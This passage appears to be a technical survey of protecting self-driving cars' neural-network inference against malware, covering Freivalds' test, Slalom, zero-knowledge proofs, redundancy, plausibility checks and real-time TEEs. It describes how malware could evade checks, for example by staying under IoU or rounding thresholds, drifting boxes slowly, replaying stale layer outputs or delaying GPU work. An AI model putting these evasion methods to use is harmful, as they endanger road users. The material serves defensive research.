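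Lindenmeier and colleagues also allow for a verifier in a protected part of the same device. In a car, it would have to run outside the operating system, for example in the secure world or on a separate processor. It would also need enough computing power to keep up with the logs, and the prototype's verifier sometimes lacked that power.

When the verifier detects a violation, it would have to keep the affected boxes from reaching the planner. This is only possible if the planner waits for the verifier's approval. If verification takes 30 ms, the inference and all other work must fit into the remaining 20 ms of a 50 ms deadline. If the planner doesn't wait and the verdict arrives 200 ms later, the planner may already have acted on four false results. The verifier would also have to treat missing evidence as a violation, because otherwise malware could avoid detection by withholding the evidence.

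The verifier would then have to start a fallback that does not depend on the compromised software, such as a second computer that can bring the car to a controlled stop. Lengert and colleagues list shutting down, resetting, erasing data memory and updating the software as possible responses for microcontrollers. These would be dangerous in a car travelling at 100 km/h unless another computer had already taken over the driving.

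SAGE's threshold gives a false alarm in about 0.5% of checks, and SAGE repeats the check after each one. At that rate, checking every frame would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. A car can't stop each time, so the verifier would need either a far lower false-alarm rate or a quick second check before starting the fallback.

Once the car has stopped, the verifier could restart the driving computer from signed software. It should save the log first, because the restarted software would still contain the flaw the attacker exploited, and engineers may be able to use the log to find the jump where the attack began.

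## Checking the results of an inference

Attestation shows which code ran, but it can miss altered weights or a trojan inside the accelerator. A car could instead let untrusted hardware compute the answer and then check that answer in a trusted place, such as a TEE on the CPU. This works even if the accelerator, its firmware and its driver are all compromised, because a wrong answer fails the check whatever caused it. The approach is only worthwhile if checking takes much less work than computing, which is true for matrix multiplication, the bulk of the work in a neural network.

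### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a fast test for matrix products in 1977. Suppose the accelerator multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a matrix C. The ordinary method takes n multiplications for each of the n² numbers in C, or n³ in total. To check C, a trusted program draws a random vector r, which is a column of n numbers, and compares two results:

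A(Br) and Cr

If C = AB, A(Br) and Cr always match. Calculating Br first avoids having to multiply A by B. Br is a single column, so calculating it takes only n² multiplications, and multiplying it by A takes another n². Calculating Cr takes n² more, so the test needs 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million, compared with 1 billion for calculating AB directly.

Take this example, in which malware has changed the last number of C from 50 to 51:

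A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]

| Random vector r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the second column of C, where the error is, by zero. If the program picks each number in r from 0 and 1, it misses this error half the time. If it picks from 0 to 9, it misses only when the second number is 0, which happens one time in ten.

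The same reasoning works for any error. Let D = C − AB, so the test misses the error only if Dr = 0. If C is wrong, D has at least one row with a non-zero number d in some position j. That row's product with r is d × rⱼ plus terms that don't depend on rⱼ. Whatever the other numbers in r are, at most one value of rⱼ makes the total zero. If the program picks from a set of |S| values and repeats the test k times with new vectors, then:

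chance of a miss ≤ 1 / |S|^k

The accelerator must not have access to r before it returns C. If malware could read r in advance and r was (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column of C and the check would still pass.

### Slalom: checking a whole network

Slalom applies this test to complete neural networks. Tramèr and Boneh ran the trusted part on an Intel Core i7-6700 desktop processor with SGX and the untrusted part on an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU. For each layer, the SGX enclave sends the input to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights and returns the product. The enclave checks the product, applies the layer's non-linear function and sends the result to the GPU as the next layer's input.

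The non-linear functions stay in the enclave because Freivalds' test doesn't work for them. The test requires that multiplying by a random vector gives the same result before or after the main calculation. The order matters for ReLU, a common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to 3 and −3 and then adding gives 3, but adding first gives 0. These functions take little computation, about 1.5% of the total for VGG16 on a single CPU thread.

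The weights don't change between frames, so the enclave can do part of the test in advance. If a layer multiplies an input x by the weights W to give y, the enclave draws a secret vector s at start-up and stores Ws. For each frame, it then only has to check that:

y · s = x · (Ws)

The check takes one multiplication for each number in the input and output. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications to compute but only 8,192 to check. The stored vectors for VGG16 take up 36 megabytes, compared with 550 for its weights. The enclave calculates Ws from the approved weights, so the check also fails if malware has changed the GPU's copy. It would catch the hardware trojan of Warnecke and colleagues for the same reason. It would also fail if the GPU returned the previous frame's product, because x has changed.

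Tramèr and Boneh ran the test twice per layer, with random numbers from a range of about a million. For a network with 50 layers, the chance of the enclave accepting a wrong result was less than 1 in 22 billion. At 20 frames per second, malware that tried to pass off a wrong result on every frame would take about 35 years on average to succeed once, and the car would detect the malware long before then.

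For most of the networks tested, Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as the enclave alone. The gain was smallest for the standard version of MobileNet, at 3.6 times, because MobileNet does so little arithmetic per layer that checking saves less. Tramèr and Boneh estimate that an unprotected GPU is at least 50 times as fast as the enclave. Even with a 20-fold gain, Slalom would therefore take at least 2.5 times as long as ordinary inference, or at least 25 ms for a network that takes 10 ms on the GPU. Part of this slowdown is due to the SGX of the time, which offered 128 megabytes of protected memory and gave no useful speed-up from running several threads.

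The traffic between the two processors could also be a problem. VGG16 requires transferring more than 50 megabytes per inference, or about 1 gigabyte per second at 20 frames per second. Orin's shared memory can easily handle that, but the GPU must stop after each layer and wait for the CPU. If each of 50 handovers took 0.2 ms, they would use up 10 ms of a 50 ms deadline. Transformers, a newer type of network, are even harder to check because their attention layers multiply two matrices that both depend on the current input, so the enclave can't prepare that part of the test in advance.

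A car could save time by protecting only the layers most sensitive to faults, as AegisDNN does. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, AegisDNN missed at most 1.7% of deadlines, compared with at least 96.5% when everything ran in the enclave. They suggest that Slalom's method could make the protected layers faster. However, malware in the kernel could find out which layers are unprotected and attack those.

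### Rounding and the smallest detectable error

Because of rounding, floating-point calculations of A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when C is correct. Slalom avoids this by converting the numbers to integers. It multiplies each one by 256 and rounds the result, so a weight of 0.3 becomes 77. The enclave then checks the products exactly, using arithmetic modulo a prime number just below 2²⁴. The conversion reduced the networks' accuracy by less than 0.5%. This approach should suit cars whose networks already use eight-bit integers, like those Keen Lab found in a Tesla.

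With floating-point numbers, the trusted program has to allow a small difference between A(Br) and Cr. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets the limit by first testing products known to be correct on the same device. For each product, it divides the largest difference by the largest number in Cr. The limit is three times the typical result. In one example, the limit was 0.000606, and a corrupted product produced a relative difference of 0.00201.

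An error far above the limit almost always fails the test, and one far below it passes. In between, the outcome depends on the random vector. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports a detection curve with these three regions for matrix products with one wrong number. An attacker who knows the limit can keep errors in the lowest region, where repeating the test doesn't help. Attacks by Yao and colleagues suggest that a tight limit leaves little room to change a network's answer, but the researchers tested other checks and didn't run the attacks on a moving car.

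*Fault-tolerant deep learning inference on CPU-GPU integrated edge devices with TEEs* (Xu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes DarkneTF, which adapts Freivalds' test to small devices. The researchers ran it on a HiKey 960, a development board with a phone chip that combines the CPU and GPU, as in a car. The GPU does the heavy calculations, and a program in the TEE checks the weights and the results of slow operations such as convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image. The researchers strengthened the randomisation so that the test would detect smaller changes.

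DarkneTF was between 3.46 and 5.57 times as fast as checked inference on the CPU alone, and needed between 0.46% and 10.22% more memory. It detected injected faults with an accuracy above 92.73%, which is far less reliable than Slalom, whose chance of missing a fault is 1 in 22 billion. Rounding errors in DarkneTF's test stayed below 0.00025, so it would be hard to detect changes smaller than roughly that. If DarkneTF missed 7% of random faults, it would still probably catch one that recurred in every frame within a frame or two. But a deliberate change that was too small to detect in one frame could go undetected in all of them.

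Such a test takes longer in practice than the number of multiplications suggests. Multiplying a matrix by a vector uses each number in the matrix only once, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. On SGX, Tramèr and Boneh found that checking products of matrices with up to 2,048 rows was only four to eight times as fast as computing them. *Kernel Contracts* partly remedies this by checking with ten random vectors at once instead of one after another, which made the checks six to seven times as fast on an NVIDIA H100.

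### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check an entire inference, including the non-linear layers, without a trusted program taking part between layers. The untrusted computer, called the prover, sends the result with a short proof that it followed from the input and a particular set of weights. The verifier needs neither the weights nor a trusted accelerator. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main steps:

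1. The prover converts the inference into equations between integers modulo a prime number.
2. It calculates short fingerprints, called commitments, of the weights and intermediate results. It cannot change these numbers afterwards without the verifier noticing.
3. For matrix products, the verifier sends random challenges, and each round of answers halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. As in Freivalds' test, a false answer is very unlikely to survive.
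4. For non-linear functions, a table lists every valid pair of input and output. The prover shows that each pair it used is in the table.

The drawback is that proofs are slow to produce. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured the time for GPT-2, a small language model, on a server with 192 CPU cores. Processing 64 tokens (fragments of text) took 94.55 ms, and proving the result with an existing system took 147.7 seconds, more than 1,500 times as long. Xia and colleagues give several reasons, including that proofs often use 256-bit numbers where an accelerator would use 8 or 16 bits, and that the prover has to commit to every intermediate value.

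zkComposer speeds this up by dividing the network into parts and proving them in parallel. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the numbers that pass between them, so the prover cannot use different numbers on each side. With five parts, proving a VGG16 inference took 20.6 seconds instead of 67. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, built a more general system that handles many types of network, and tested it on a server with 64 threads. The table also includes zkLLM, an earlier system for language models.

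| System | Network | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkComposer | AlexNet | 9.8 s | About 1 ms |
| zkComposer | VGG16 | 20.6 s | Under 1 ms |
| ZKTorch | ResNet-50 | 6,270 s | 63 s |
| ZKTorch | RetinaNet | 53,052 s | 1,171 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 2.4 s |

The proof for VGG16 takes 412 times as long as a 50 ms deadline, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 570 metres. RetinaNet is the closest to the camera example because it draws boxes around objects in an 800 by 800 pixel image. Its proof took almost 15 hours. Running many provers side by side would produce more proofs per hour, but each frame's proof would still arrive far too late.

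Newer systems may be much faster. In August 2026 the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for a language model with 31 billion weights on a single H100. That is 0.019 seconds per token, but it is an average over a long text. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the company did not publish how long a complete proof takes. Checking a proof took between 157 and 648 ms, so verification alone would miss a 50 ms deadline.

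A weaker kind of proof could be fast enough. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to all intermediate results of an inference, then reveals only those along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 ms and checking took 12.4 ms. The guarantee is statistical and depends on assumptions about how much the intermediate results of different models differ. The method is therefore probably better at detecting a substituted network than at detecting a change to two weights, which was enough to steer the simulated car in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

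A car doesn't need the zero-knowledge property while driving, because the manufacturer supplies both the network and the verifier, but removing it would not make the proofs fast enough. Tramèr and Boneh estimate that SafetyNets, a 2017 proof system that doesn't hide the weights, has at most 1/200 of the throughput of running the network in an enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs could be more useful after a crash. A manufacturer could prove to investigators what its approved network would have computed from a recorded frame, without revealing the weights, and a wait of 20 seconds or even 15 hours would be acceptable.

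### Two computers with the same software

Car makers already use a simpler check, which is to do the calculation twice and compare. Its value depends on whether the two computers fail independently:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong if the first is wrong)

Suppose random faults, such as those caused by particle strikes, corrupt one inference in a billion on each of two computers. The faults are independent, so both computers go wrong on the same frame about once in 10¹⁸ frames. Even then, their wrong answers would probably differ, and comparing them would still catch the error.

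Malware breaks this independence. If both computers run the same software, a flaw that lets an attacker into one also exists in the other, so the last factor in the formula may be close to 1. If the malware makes the same change to the weights on both computers, they will calculate the same false boxes from the same frame without the malware having to coordinate its actions.

Tesla described a production design of this kind when it introduced its Hardware 3 driving computer in April 2019. The board has two identical chips, each with its own memory and its own copy of the operating system. Each chip plans what the car should do, the two exchange plans, and the car acts on the plan if they agree. Tesla presented this as protection against breakdowns, since the car could keep driving if one chip failed. Hardware 4 also has two identical chips, but Tesla has changed its software substantially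 since 2019 and may now divide the work differently.

This design should catch a random error in one chip. If both chips ran the same vulnerable program, however, it would do much less against an intrusion like Keen Lab's in 2017, which exploited the program that installs updates. Many safety microcontrollers use lockstep, in which two CPU cores execute the same instructions and a circuit continuously compares their outputs. Lockstep detects random faults very well but cannot detect malware, because both cores execute it correctly and their outputs match.

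Comparing the two computers' results can reveal malware that controls only one of them, provided that the malware can't bypass the comparison. It could do so if the infected computer can send commands directly to the steering, so the comparison should run on a separate component between the computers and the actuators. A mismatch between two computers also doesn't show which one is wrong. With three, the car could follow the majority and keep driving, but the third computer adds cost, and malware that infected two of them would control the majority.

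### Different software and hardware

Manufacturers can reduce the risk of a shared flaw by making the computers different. Each flight computer in the Boeing 777, in service since 1995, contains processors from three manufacturers, with software built with different compilers. A car maker could run one computer on Linux and the other on QNX, or use accelerators from two suppliers.

Differences between programs don't guarantee independent failures. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write a program from the same specification, then ran every version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, partly because the programmers had made similar mistakes. That experiment concerned accidental errors. Against malware, differences between the operating layers matter most. A single exploit can compromise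 two different neural networks that share a kernel and driver, while compromising one network that runs on two unrelated operating systems normally requires two exploits. Getting the second exploit is easier than it used to be, now that AI agents can build Linux exploits cheaply.

Diversity also makes comparison less exact. The same network on two types of accelerator gives slightly different numbers, and two different networks will draw noticeably different boxes. A common measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union:

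IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by either

A program might treat two boxes as the same object if their intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. Suppose both computers place a pedestrian in a box 100 pixels wide, and malware on one of them moves its box sideways by d pixels. The IoU is then (100 − d)/(100 + d), which stays above 0.5 for shifts of up to 33 pixels, so the malware could move the box by about a third of its width without causing a mismatch. A stricter threshold would reduce the possible shift but cause more false alarms, because uncompromised networks also produce different boxes. The attack on Apollo by Jha and colleagues used small shifts of this kind.

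### Plausibility checks against other sensors

A plausibility check compares the result with other information, such as radar measurements or the laws of motion. If the camera network reports an empty lane while radar detects an object 40 metres ahead, at least one of them is wrong. Such checks take little computing time because they compare short lists of objects rather than millions of intermediate numbers. Unlike Freivalds' test, they can also reveal a false camera frame or a correctly computed inference that missed a pedestrian.

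Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases its "True Redundancy" design on separate sensors. One subsystem uses only cameras, the other uses only radar and lidar, and each builds its own model of the surroundings. These subsystems are more diverse than two computers that process the same images, because a fault in a camera cannot affect what the radar measures.

Radar can check only some of the camera's results. It cannot read a speed limit or see the colour of a traffic light, and it may have trouble distinguishing a stationary pedestrian from a post. A car that braked whenever the two sensors disagreed would often brake for no reason, so the check has to tolerate some disagreement. Malware could keep its changes within that tolerance or alter only the results that radar cannot check.

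Checks on motion have a similar limit. A pedestrian who moves two metres between frames 50 ms apart would be travelling at 40 metres per second, so a program can safely reject that result. But malware could move the box by five centimetres per frame, which would look plausible because it matches a slow walk of 1 metre per second. After two seconds, the box would be two metres from the pedestrian.

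Another sensor, such as radar, might expose the growing gap, but only if its data bypasses the compromised operating system, where malware could alter it. The radar would need its own path to the component that compares its measurements with the camera's boxes, for example through a separate microcontroller that the driving computer cannot reprogram.

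## Meeting deadlines under attack

Malware can delay an inference without changing the code, weights or bounding boxes. Every check then passes, but the planner has nothing new to act on. Many TEEs are vulnerable to this because the untrusted operating system controls when protected programs run. Habeeb and Chen (2026) note in *Ringmaster* that a hostile operating system could slow a protected program by supplying a page of memory late, or could kill the program.

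### How malware can delay an inference

TrustZone can stop the ordinary operating system from changing protected memory, but an inference also needs time on the CPU and GPU. Malware in the operating system can wake the application late, hold back GPU commands, slow down DMA transfers or lower the GPU's clock rate. It can also keep the GPU busy with other work. If an inference takes 30 ms and malware launches a 25 ms GPU kernel just before it, the bounding boxes arrive after 55 ms and miss a 50 ms deadline. Real-time researchers use the term priority inversion for less urgent work holding up more urgent work.

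This also happens without an attacker. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UrgenGo*, blame closed GPU drivers, which give car makers little control over the order in which GPU work runs. They built a scheduler that delays and groups GPU kernel launches by urgency, and installed it on a self-driving bus. The scheduler missed 61% fewer deadlines than the best earlier one. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) describes a simpler remedy, which lets only one application at a time use the GPU of a Jetson AGX Xavier, the generation before Orin. Both remedies assume that the software is not malicious. Malware in the operating system's kernel could bypass the bus's scheduler, or take exclusive access to the GPU and never release it.

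Attackers outside the operating system have fewer ways to cause delays. In *An Investigation of Denial of Service Attacks on Autonomous Driving Software* (2024), driving software on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, kept its delays acceptable for about 900 seconds of driving under attack. Crafted images can cause worse delays. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that the two strongest attacks of this kind made object detectors too slow for 30 frames per second, even on an A100 data-centre GPU. A TEE doesn't prevent this, because the approved program itself does the extra work. The paper's remedy was a more robust detector, which took 13 to 23 ms under attack on a Jetson Orin NX.

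### AvaGPU's joint schedule for CPU and GPU

Wang and colleagues built AvaGPU to keep urgent GPU tasks on time under a compromised operating system. It runs the inference in the secure world. A timer outside the normal world's control interrupts the CPU, and a small trusted scheduler then decides which world runs next. Malware could still try to use up CPU time with a flood of interrupts, so AvaGPU gives interrupt handling a fixed time budget.

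The GPU follows the CPU's schedule. While the CPU is in the secure world, the GPU runs secure-world work first. Within each world, a GPU task inherits the priority of the CPU program that launched it, so an urgent inference no longer waits behind a less urgent job.

The prototype gives the highest priority to the tasks that repeat most often. Whether they all finish in time depends on the utilisation U, the share of time that they need together:

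U = C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + ...

A task's utilization is its running time divided by the time between its runs. A result from 1973 guarantees that every task finishes before its next run if the tasks' total utilization is at most about 69%, however many tasks there are. Above that, tasks may still meet their deadlines, but the result no longer guarantees it. An inference that takes 30 ms and repeats every 50 ms already uses 60%, which leaves about 9% for all other tasks. A car that relies on this guarantee must therefore leave at least about 31% of its processor time idle.

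### GPU kernels that pause on request

The 69% rule also assumes that the scheduler can interrupt any task at any moment. Mainstream GPUs offered software no way to do this in 2023, so AvaGPU's compiler adds the ability to each GPU kernel:

1. The compiler limits the GPU kernel to as many threads as the GPU can run at once. Each thread handles several pieces of work in turn, so no threads wait in a hardware queue that software cannot stop.
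2. At chosen points, the threads read a flag that the trusted scheduler controls.
3. If the flag is set, the GPU kernel saves its registers and ends, leaving its data in memory.
4. When the scheduler launches the GPU kernel again, it restores the registers and continues from the same point.

Malware could submit a GPU kernel without this extra code, so AvaGPU runs GPU kernels from the normal world only if the developer has signed them. It makes their code read-only to the operating system before checking the signature. But a signed GPU kernel may have a flaw that lets an attacker trap it in a loop that never reads the flag.

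To catch this, AvaGPU monitors the progress of the protected inference. The inference sets a mark in secure memory each time it passes a checkpoint, and a secure timer goes off when the next mark is due. If the mark is missing, AvaGPU kills the GPU task that isn't responding and pauses all other GPU work from the normal world until the inference has finished.

An attack can then waste no more than the time between two checkpoints. More checkpoints shorten this delay, but each one also takes time. AvaGPU searches for the cheapest arrangement that satisfies:

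e + g + n × c ≤ D

Here e is the normal running time, g the longest gap between checkpoints, n the number of checkpoints, c the time each checkpoint takes and D the deadline. Suppose an inference takes 30 ms, its deadline is 50 ms and each checkpoint takes 0.1 ms. With a single checkpoint at the end, the worst case is 30 + 30 + 0.1 = 60.1 ms, which is too late. Adding a second checkpoint halfway through reduces this to 30 + 15 + 0.2 = 45.2 ms.

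### A small trusted driver

Protected scheduling would achieve little if malware could still operate the GPU directly. AvaGPU uses stage-2 translation to keep the normal world from writing to the GPU's control registers. The ordinary driver must send its requests to a trusted program, which will not, for example, lower the clock rate while a protected task is running.

Moving NVIDIA's whole Jetson GPU driver into the secure world would have added about 46,000 lines of code to the TCB. Much of a driver's work is repetitive, so Wang and colleagues recorded the sequences of register reads and writes that the driver uses to run a task. AvaGPU replays these sequences with the current memory addresses filled in, so only the code for managing memory and command buffers had to move. The trusted driver has 5,331 lines, and AvaGPU adds 7,301 lines in all, including the scheduler and stage-2 translation.

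### Tests on a Jetson AGX Orin

Wang and colleagues tested two attacks. In the first, malware with kernel privileges lowered the GPU's clock rate from 1.3 GHz to 115 MHz while three drone applications were running. In the second, five GPU programs with a deliberate flaw went into endless loops and competed with Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars. The table shows average running times.

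| Task | Attack | Deadline | No attack | Attack without AvaGPU | Attack with AvaGPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Lower clock rate | 50 ms | 10.6 ms | 56.2 ms | 12.3 ms |
| Image classification | Lower clock rate | 50 ms | 1.6 ms | 38.9 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Image compression | Lower clock rate | 50 ms | 11.5 ms | 54.3 ms | 13.3 ms |
| Autoware's 3D detection and tracking | Endless loops | 250 ms | 48 ms | 339 ms | 57 ms |

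The lower clock rate made the drone applications miss 85% of their deadlines. With AvaGPU, the applications met their deadlines. In the Autoware test, even the fastest run under attack took 281 ms, so every run was late, and Autoware lost track of the objects around the car. A car at 100 km/h travels 9.4 metres in 339 ms. With AvaGPU, the slowest Autoware run took 65 ms.

The Autoware deadline was loose, though. An average of 57 ms would be too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 50 ms, and even the 48 ms measured without protection would leave almost no time for anything else. A car would need a faster neural network or chip before AvaGPU could help it meet a 50 ms deadline.

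AvaGPU's average overhead of 15.87% comes mostly from pausing. Saving and restoring GPU programs adds 5.4 percentage points, and reading the flag adds 3.5. Programs that use only the CPU slowed down by 2.25%. In another test, ten malicious programs flooded the GPU with work. Every legitimate task missed its deadlines without AvaGPU. With AvaGPU, legitimate tasks missed deadlines only when their utilisation exceeded 69%, as the theory predicts.

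These results are good evidence that software can protect deadlines on the kind of chip cars use. The biggest practical obstacle is probably that AvaGPU's compiler needs the source code of every GPU program, and much of NVIDIA's own library code is closed source. NVIDIA could compile that code itself, or use the newer CUDA feature for pausing and resuming GPU programs, which the trusted scheduler would then have to control.

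Memory is another possible weakness. Orin's CPU and GPU share it, so malware on other CPU cores could slow an inference by reading and writing as fast as possible. The progress checks would detect the delay, but AvaGPU responds by stopping other GPU tasks, which would not help if the delay came from the CPU. A car would also need to limit the normal world's memory traffic.

### AegisDNN: protecting only some layers

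AegisDNN (Xiang et al., 2021) tries to meet deadlines by running only the layers that matter most in an SGX enclave, because running all of AlexNet there slows it 40-fold.

They first measured how long each layer takes inside and outside the enclave, and how often faults in that layer alone change the network's answer. In AlexNet, layer 17 took 1,184 ms in the enclave, and faults in its weights changed 9% of answers. Layer 19 took only 262 ms, and faults in its weights changed 39%, so protecting it prevents more errors in less time. Neighbouring layers are also worth protecting together, because the data passing between them then stays in the enclave.

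AlexNet has 22 layers in this test, which gives about 4.2 million possible combinations. Testing all of them would have taken an estimated 33 years. Xiang and colleagues tested 1,024, fitted a statistical model to predict the results for the others, and used an optimisation algorithm to choose a combination that was accurate and fast enough.

They then ran seven tasks on a desktop computer to imitate a car with several cameras. The tasks had deadlines from 30 to 300 ms and used three networks, which read traffic signs, classified objects and steered. The table shows the results when one bit in a million was wrong and the attacker targeted the most damaging bits.

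| Where the networks ran | Answers the faults did not change | Answers both unchanged and on time |
|---|---|---|
| GPU only | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Enclave only | 100% | 3% |
| AegisDNN | 93.1% | 92.9% |

When everything ran in the enclave, work arrived faster than the CPU could finish it, and the backlog grew until the average answer took more than 1,200 times its deadline. In a second test, on networks with eight-bit weights, a stronger attack made every answer from the unprotected GPU wrong, while AegisDNN kept 99.5% correct.

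AegisDNN thus works well against a limited number of faults. But its threat model also treats the operating system as untrusted, and malware that controls the operating system has no such limit. AlexNet has about 61 million 32-bit weights, or about 2 billion bits, so one wrong bit in a million means about 2,000 wrong bits. Malware in the kernel can rewrite every weight in the unprotected layers, along with everything those layers produce.

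Xiang and colleagues argue that attackers could not find the most damaging bits in practice, because the enclave hides the protected layers. But an attacker who can overwrite whole buffers doesn't need to find them. Malware could save the output of an unprotected layer while the road is empty and put it back when a pedestrian appears. The enclave would process the old output correctly and report an empty road. If the network's last layer ran on the GPU, malware could overwrite the network's answer directly. The 93.1% figure therefore doesn't apply to this attacker.

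Even Rowhammer may exceed the assumed limit. GPUThor produced roughly 14 bit flips per million bits on an RTX A6000 without ECC, although an attacker might not be able to produce them all at once in a network's weights.

Checking every GPU layer with Freivalds' test, as Slalom does, would detect wrong answers but would not protect the deadlines. AegisDNN uses ordinary software locks to give one task at a time access to the GPU or the enclave, and malware could hold a lock indefinitely. Habeeb and Chen doubt that SGX will ever guarantee timing, because it relies on the untrusted operating system for scheduling and page tables.

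### Ringmaster and other real-time TEEs

According to Habeeb and Chen, one reason companies rarely use TEEs for urgent work is that designs that guarantee CPU time usually give programs no access to files or the network, while designs that offer these services let the operating system block the program. Ringmaster provides both guaranteed CPU time and these services on Arm processors. A small trusted operating system schedules the protected programs and runs Linux as another task with a limited time budget. It also controls the safety-critical devices.

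When a protected program needs a service from Linux, such as sending data over the network, it adds a request to a queue in shared memory and keeps running. If Linux never replies, the program loses that service but keeps its CPU time. The trusted operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux.

The researchers tested Ringmaster on a drone with a Raspberry Pi 4B, which planned the route and used lidar to avoid obstacles. Without protection, killing the planning program made the drone fail the test. With Ringmaster, the drone avoided the obstacle even when they used up the system's resources or crashed Linux completely. Reading and writing large amounts of data in a protected program was at most 3% slower than in an ordinary Linux program.

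A car's driving computer would be harder to protect this way. Ringmaster does not cover GPUs and leaves competition for memory and caches to other research. Its trusted devices use simple connections, such as serial ports and the CAN bus, which have small drivers. Camera drivers are much larger. A manufacturer could use Ringmaster's approach for the planner and AvaGPU's for the GPU, but nobody has published a test of this combination.

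Trusted code can also cause delays. If it runs without interruption, a real-time operating system may keep time incorrectly. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) addresses this problem.

Most timing evidence comes from measurements, which cannot rule out a slower run than any observed. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), which tests whether an attestation verdict arrives while a vehicle can still use it, therefore reports measured times rather than a guaranteed maximum. Its time limit for a verdict depends on the physical situation, which would make sense for a car too, since a verdict that takes 200 ms may be fast enough in a car park but too slow on a motorway.

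### When there is no valid result

If the protection detects an attack, discards the boxes and has no replacements, the planner can probably continue for a single frame by using the previous boxes and predicting where each object has moved. Engineers call a system "weakly hard" if it tolerates a limited number of missed deadlines, such as one in any five. *REPOSE* (2026) examines the trade-offs of securing such systems. A trusted component would have to count the misses, and malware could still cause as many as the limit allows. At 20 frames per second, a limit of one miss in five would mean the planner could be working from an old frame four times a second.

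Beyond the limit, the car has to stop. The usual goal is a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot continue its trip. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that this concept assumes less motion means less risk.

A car could prepare its stop in advance. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes planners that always verify a path to a safe state. A separate controller could store the latest such path and follow it without new bounding boxes. But braking from 100 km/h at a moderate 4 metres per second squared takes about seven seconds and 96 metres, and the controller would not detect a pedestrian who stepped into the road during that time.

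Braking twice as hard would halve both figures but increase the danger from behind. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier simulations of a car braking in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle following, from which they concluded that this could be unsafe. They don't count a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well.

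Stopping safely therefore requires perception, which the attack has taken away. *Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025) likewise warns that fallback planning that relies on perception remains vulnerable to sensor failures and attacks. The best solution is probably a second, simpler system that is always running, with its own sensors, software and access to the brakes and steering. Brettin and colleagues propose a dedicated system for this purpose, although theirs is for remotely driven cars that lose their connection. The second system would only need to find a clear path and stop, so it could use a much smaller network. It could also take longer over each frame as the car slows, since a car at 20 km/h travels only 1.1 metres in 200 ms.

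This second system must not share the flaw that let the malware in. It also needs its own protected inference, but the overhead is much lower for a small network. PilotNet, for example, slowed only modestly in an enclave.

The car may still be in danger after it stops. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), so this was apparently not an attack. Nobody reported injuries, but videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stationary cars (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026).

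An attacker might be able to cause something similar by deliberately triggering the protection in many cars at once. Stopping is still better than letting malware control the car, but this risk means a fallback has to do more than halt in the lane. The first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, adopted in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), specify when a car must reach a safer condition but leave the method largely to manufacturers. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists stopping in the lane as one possible outcome, alongside stopping on the hard shoulder or in the nearest parking space.

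*Automated vehicles* (2026) recommends checking whether a car that has stopped in its lane can still drive slowly to the side of the road. It also warns that a faulty car might swerve into the next lane and stop somewhere worse. After an attack, the second system should therefore move the car to the roadside, with the compromised computer cut off from the steering.

The compromised computer could meanwhile return to software known to be good. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) describes this for the small control units in a car, which restore their most recent sound firmware when a check fails. These units typically have to start within 50 to 100 ms, which is too little time to verify a signature over all their firmware, so they use faster checks that may need several attempts to detect a change. The driving computer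 has time for a full check while the car is stationary, but it should still refuse old versions with known flaws.
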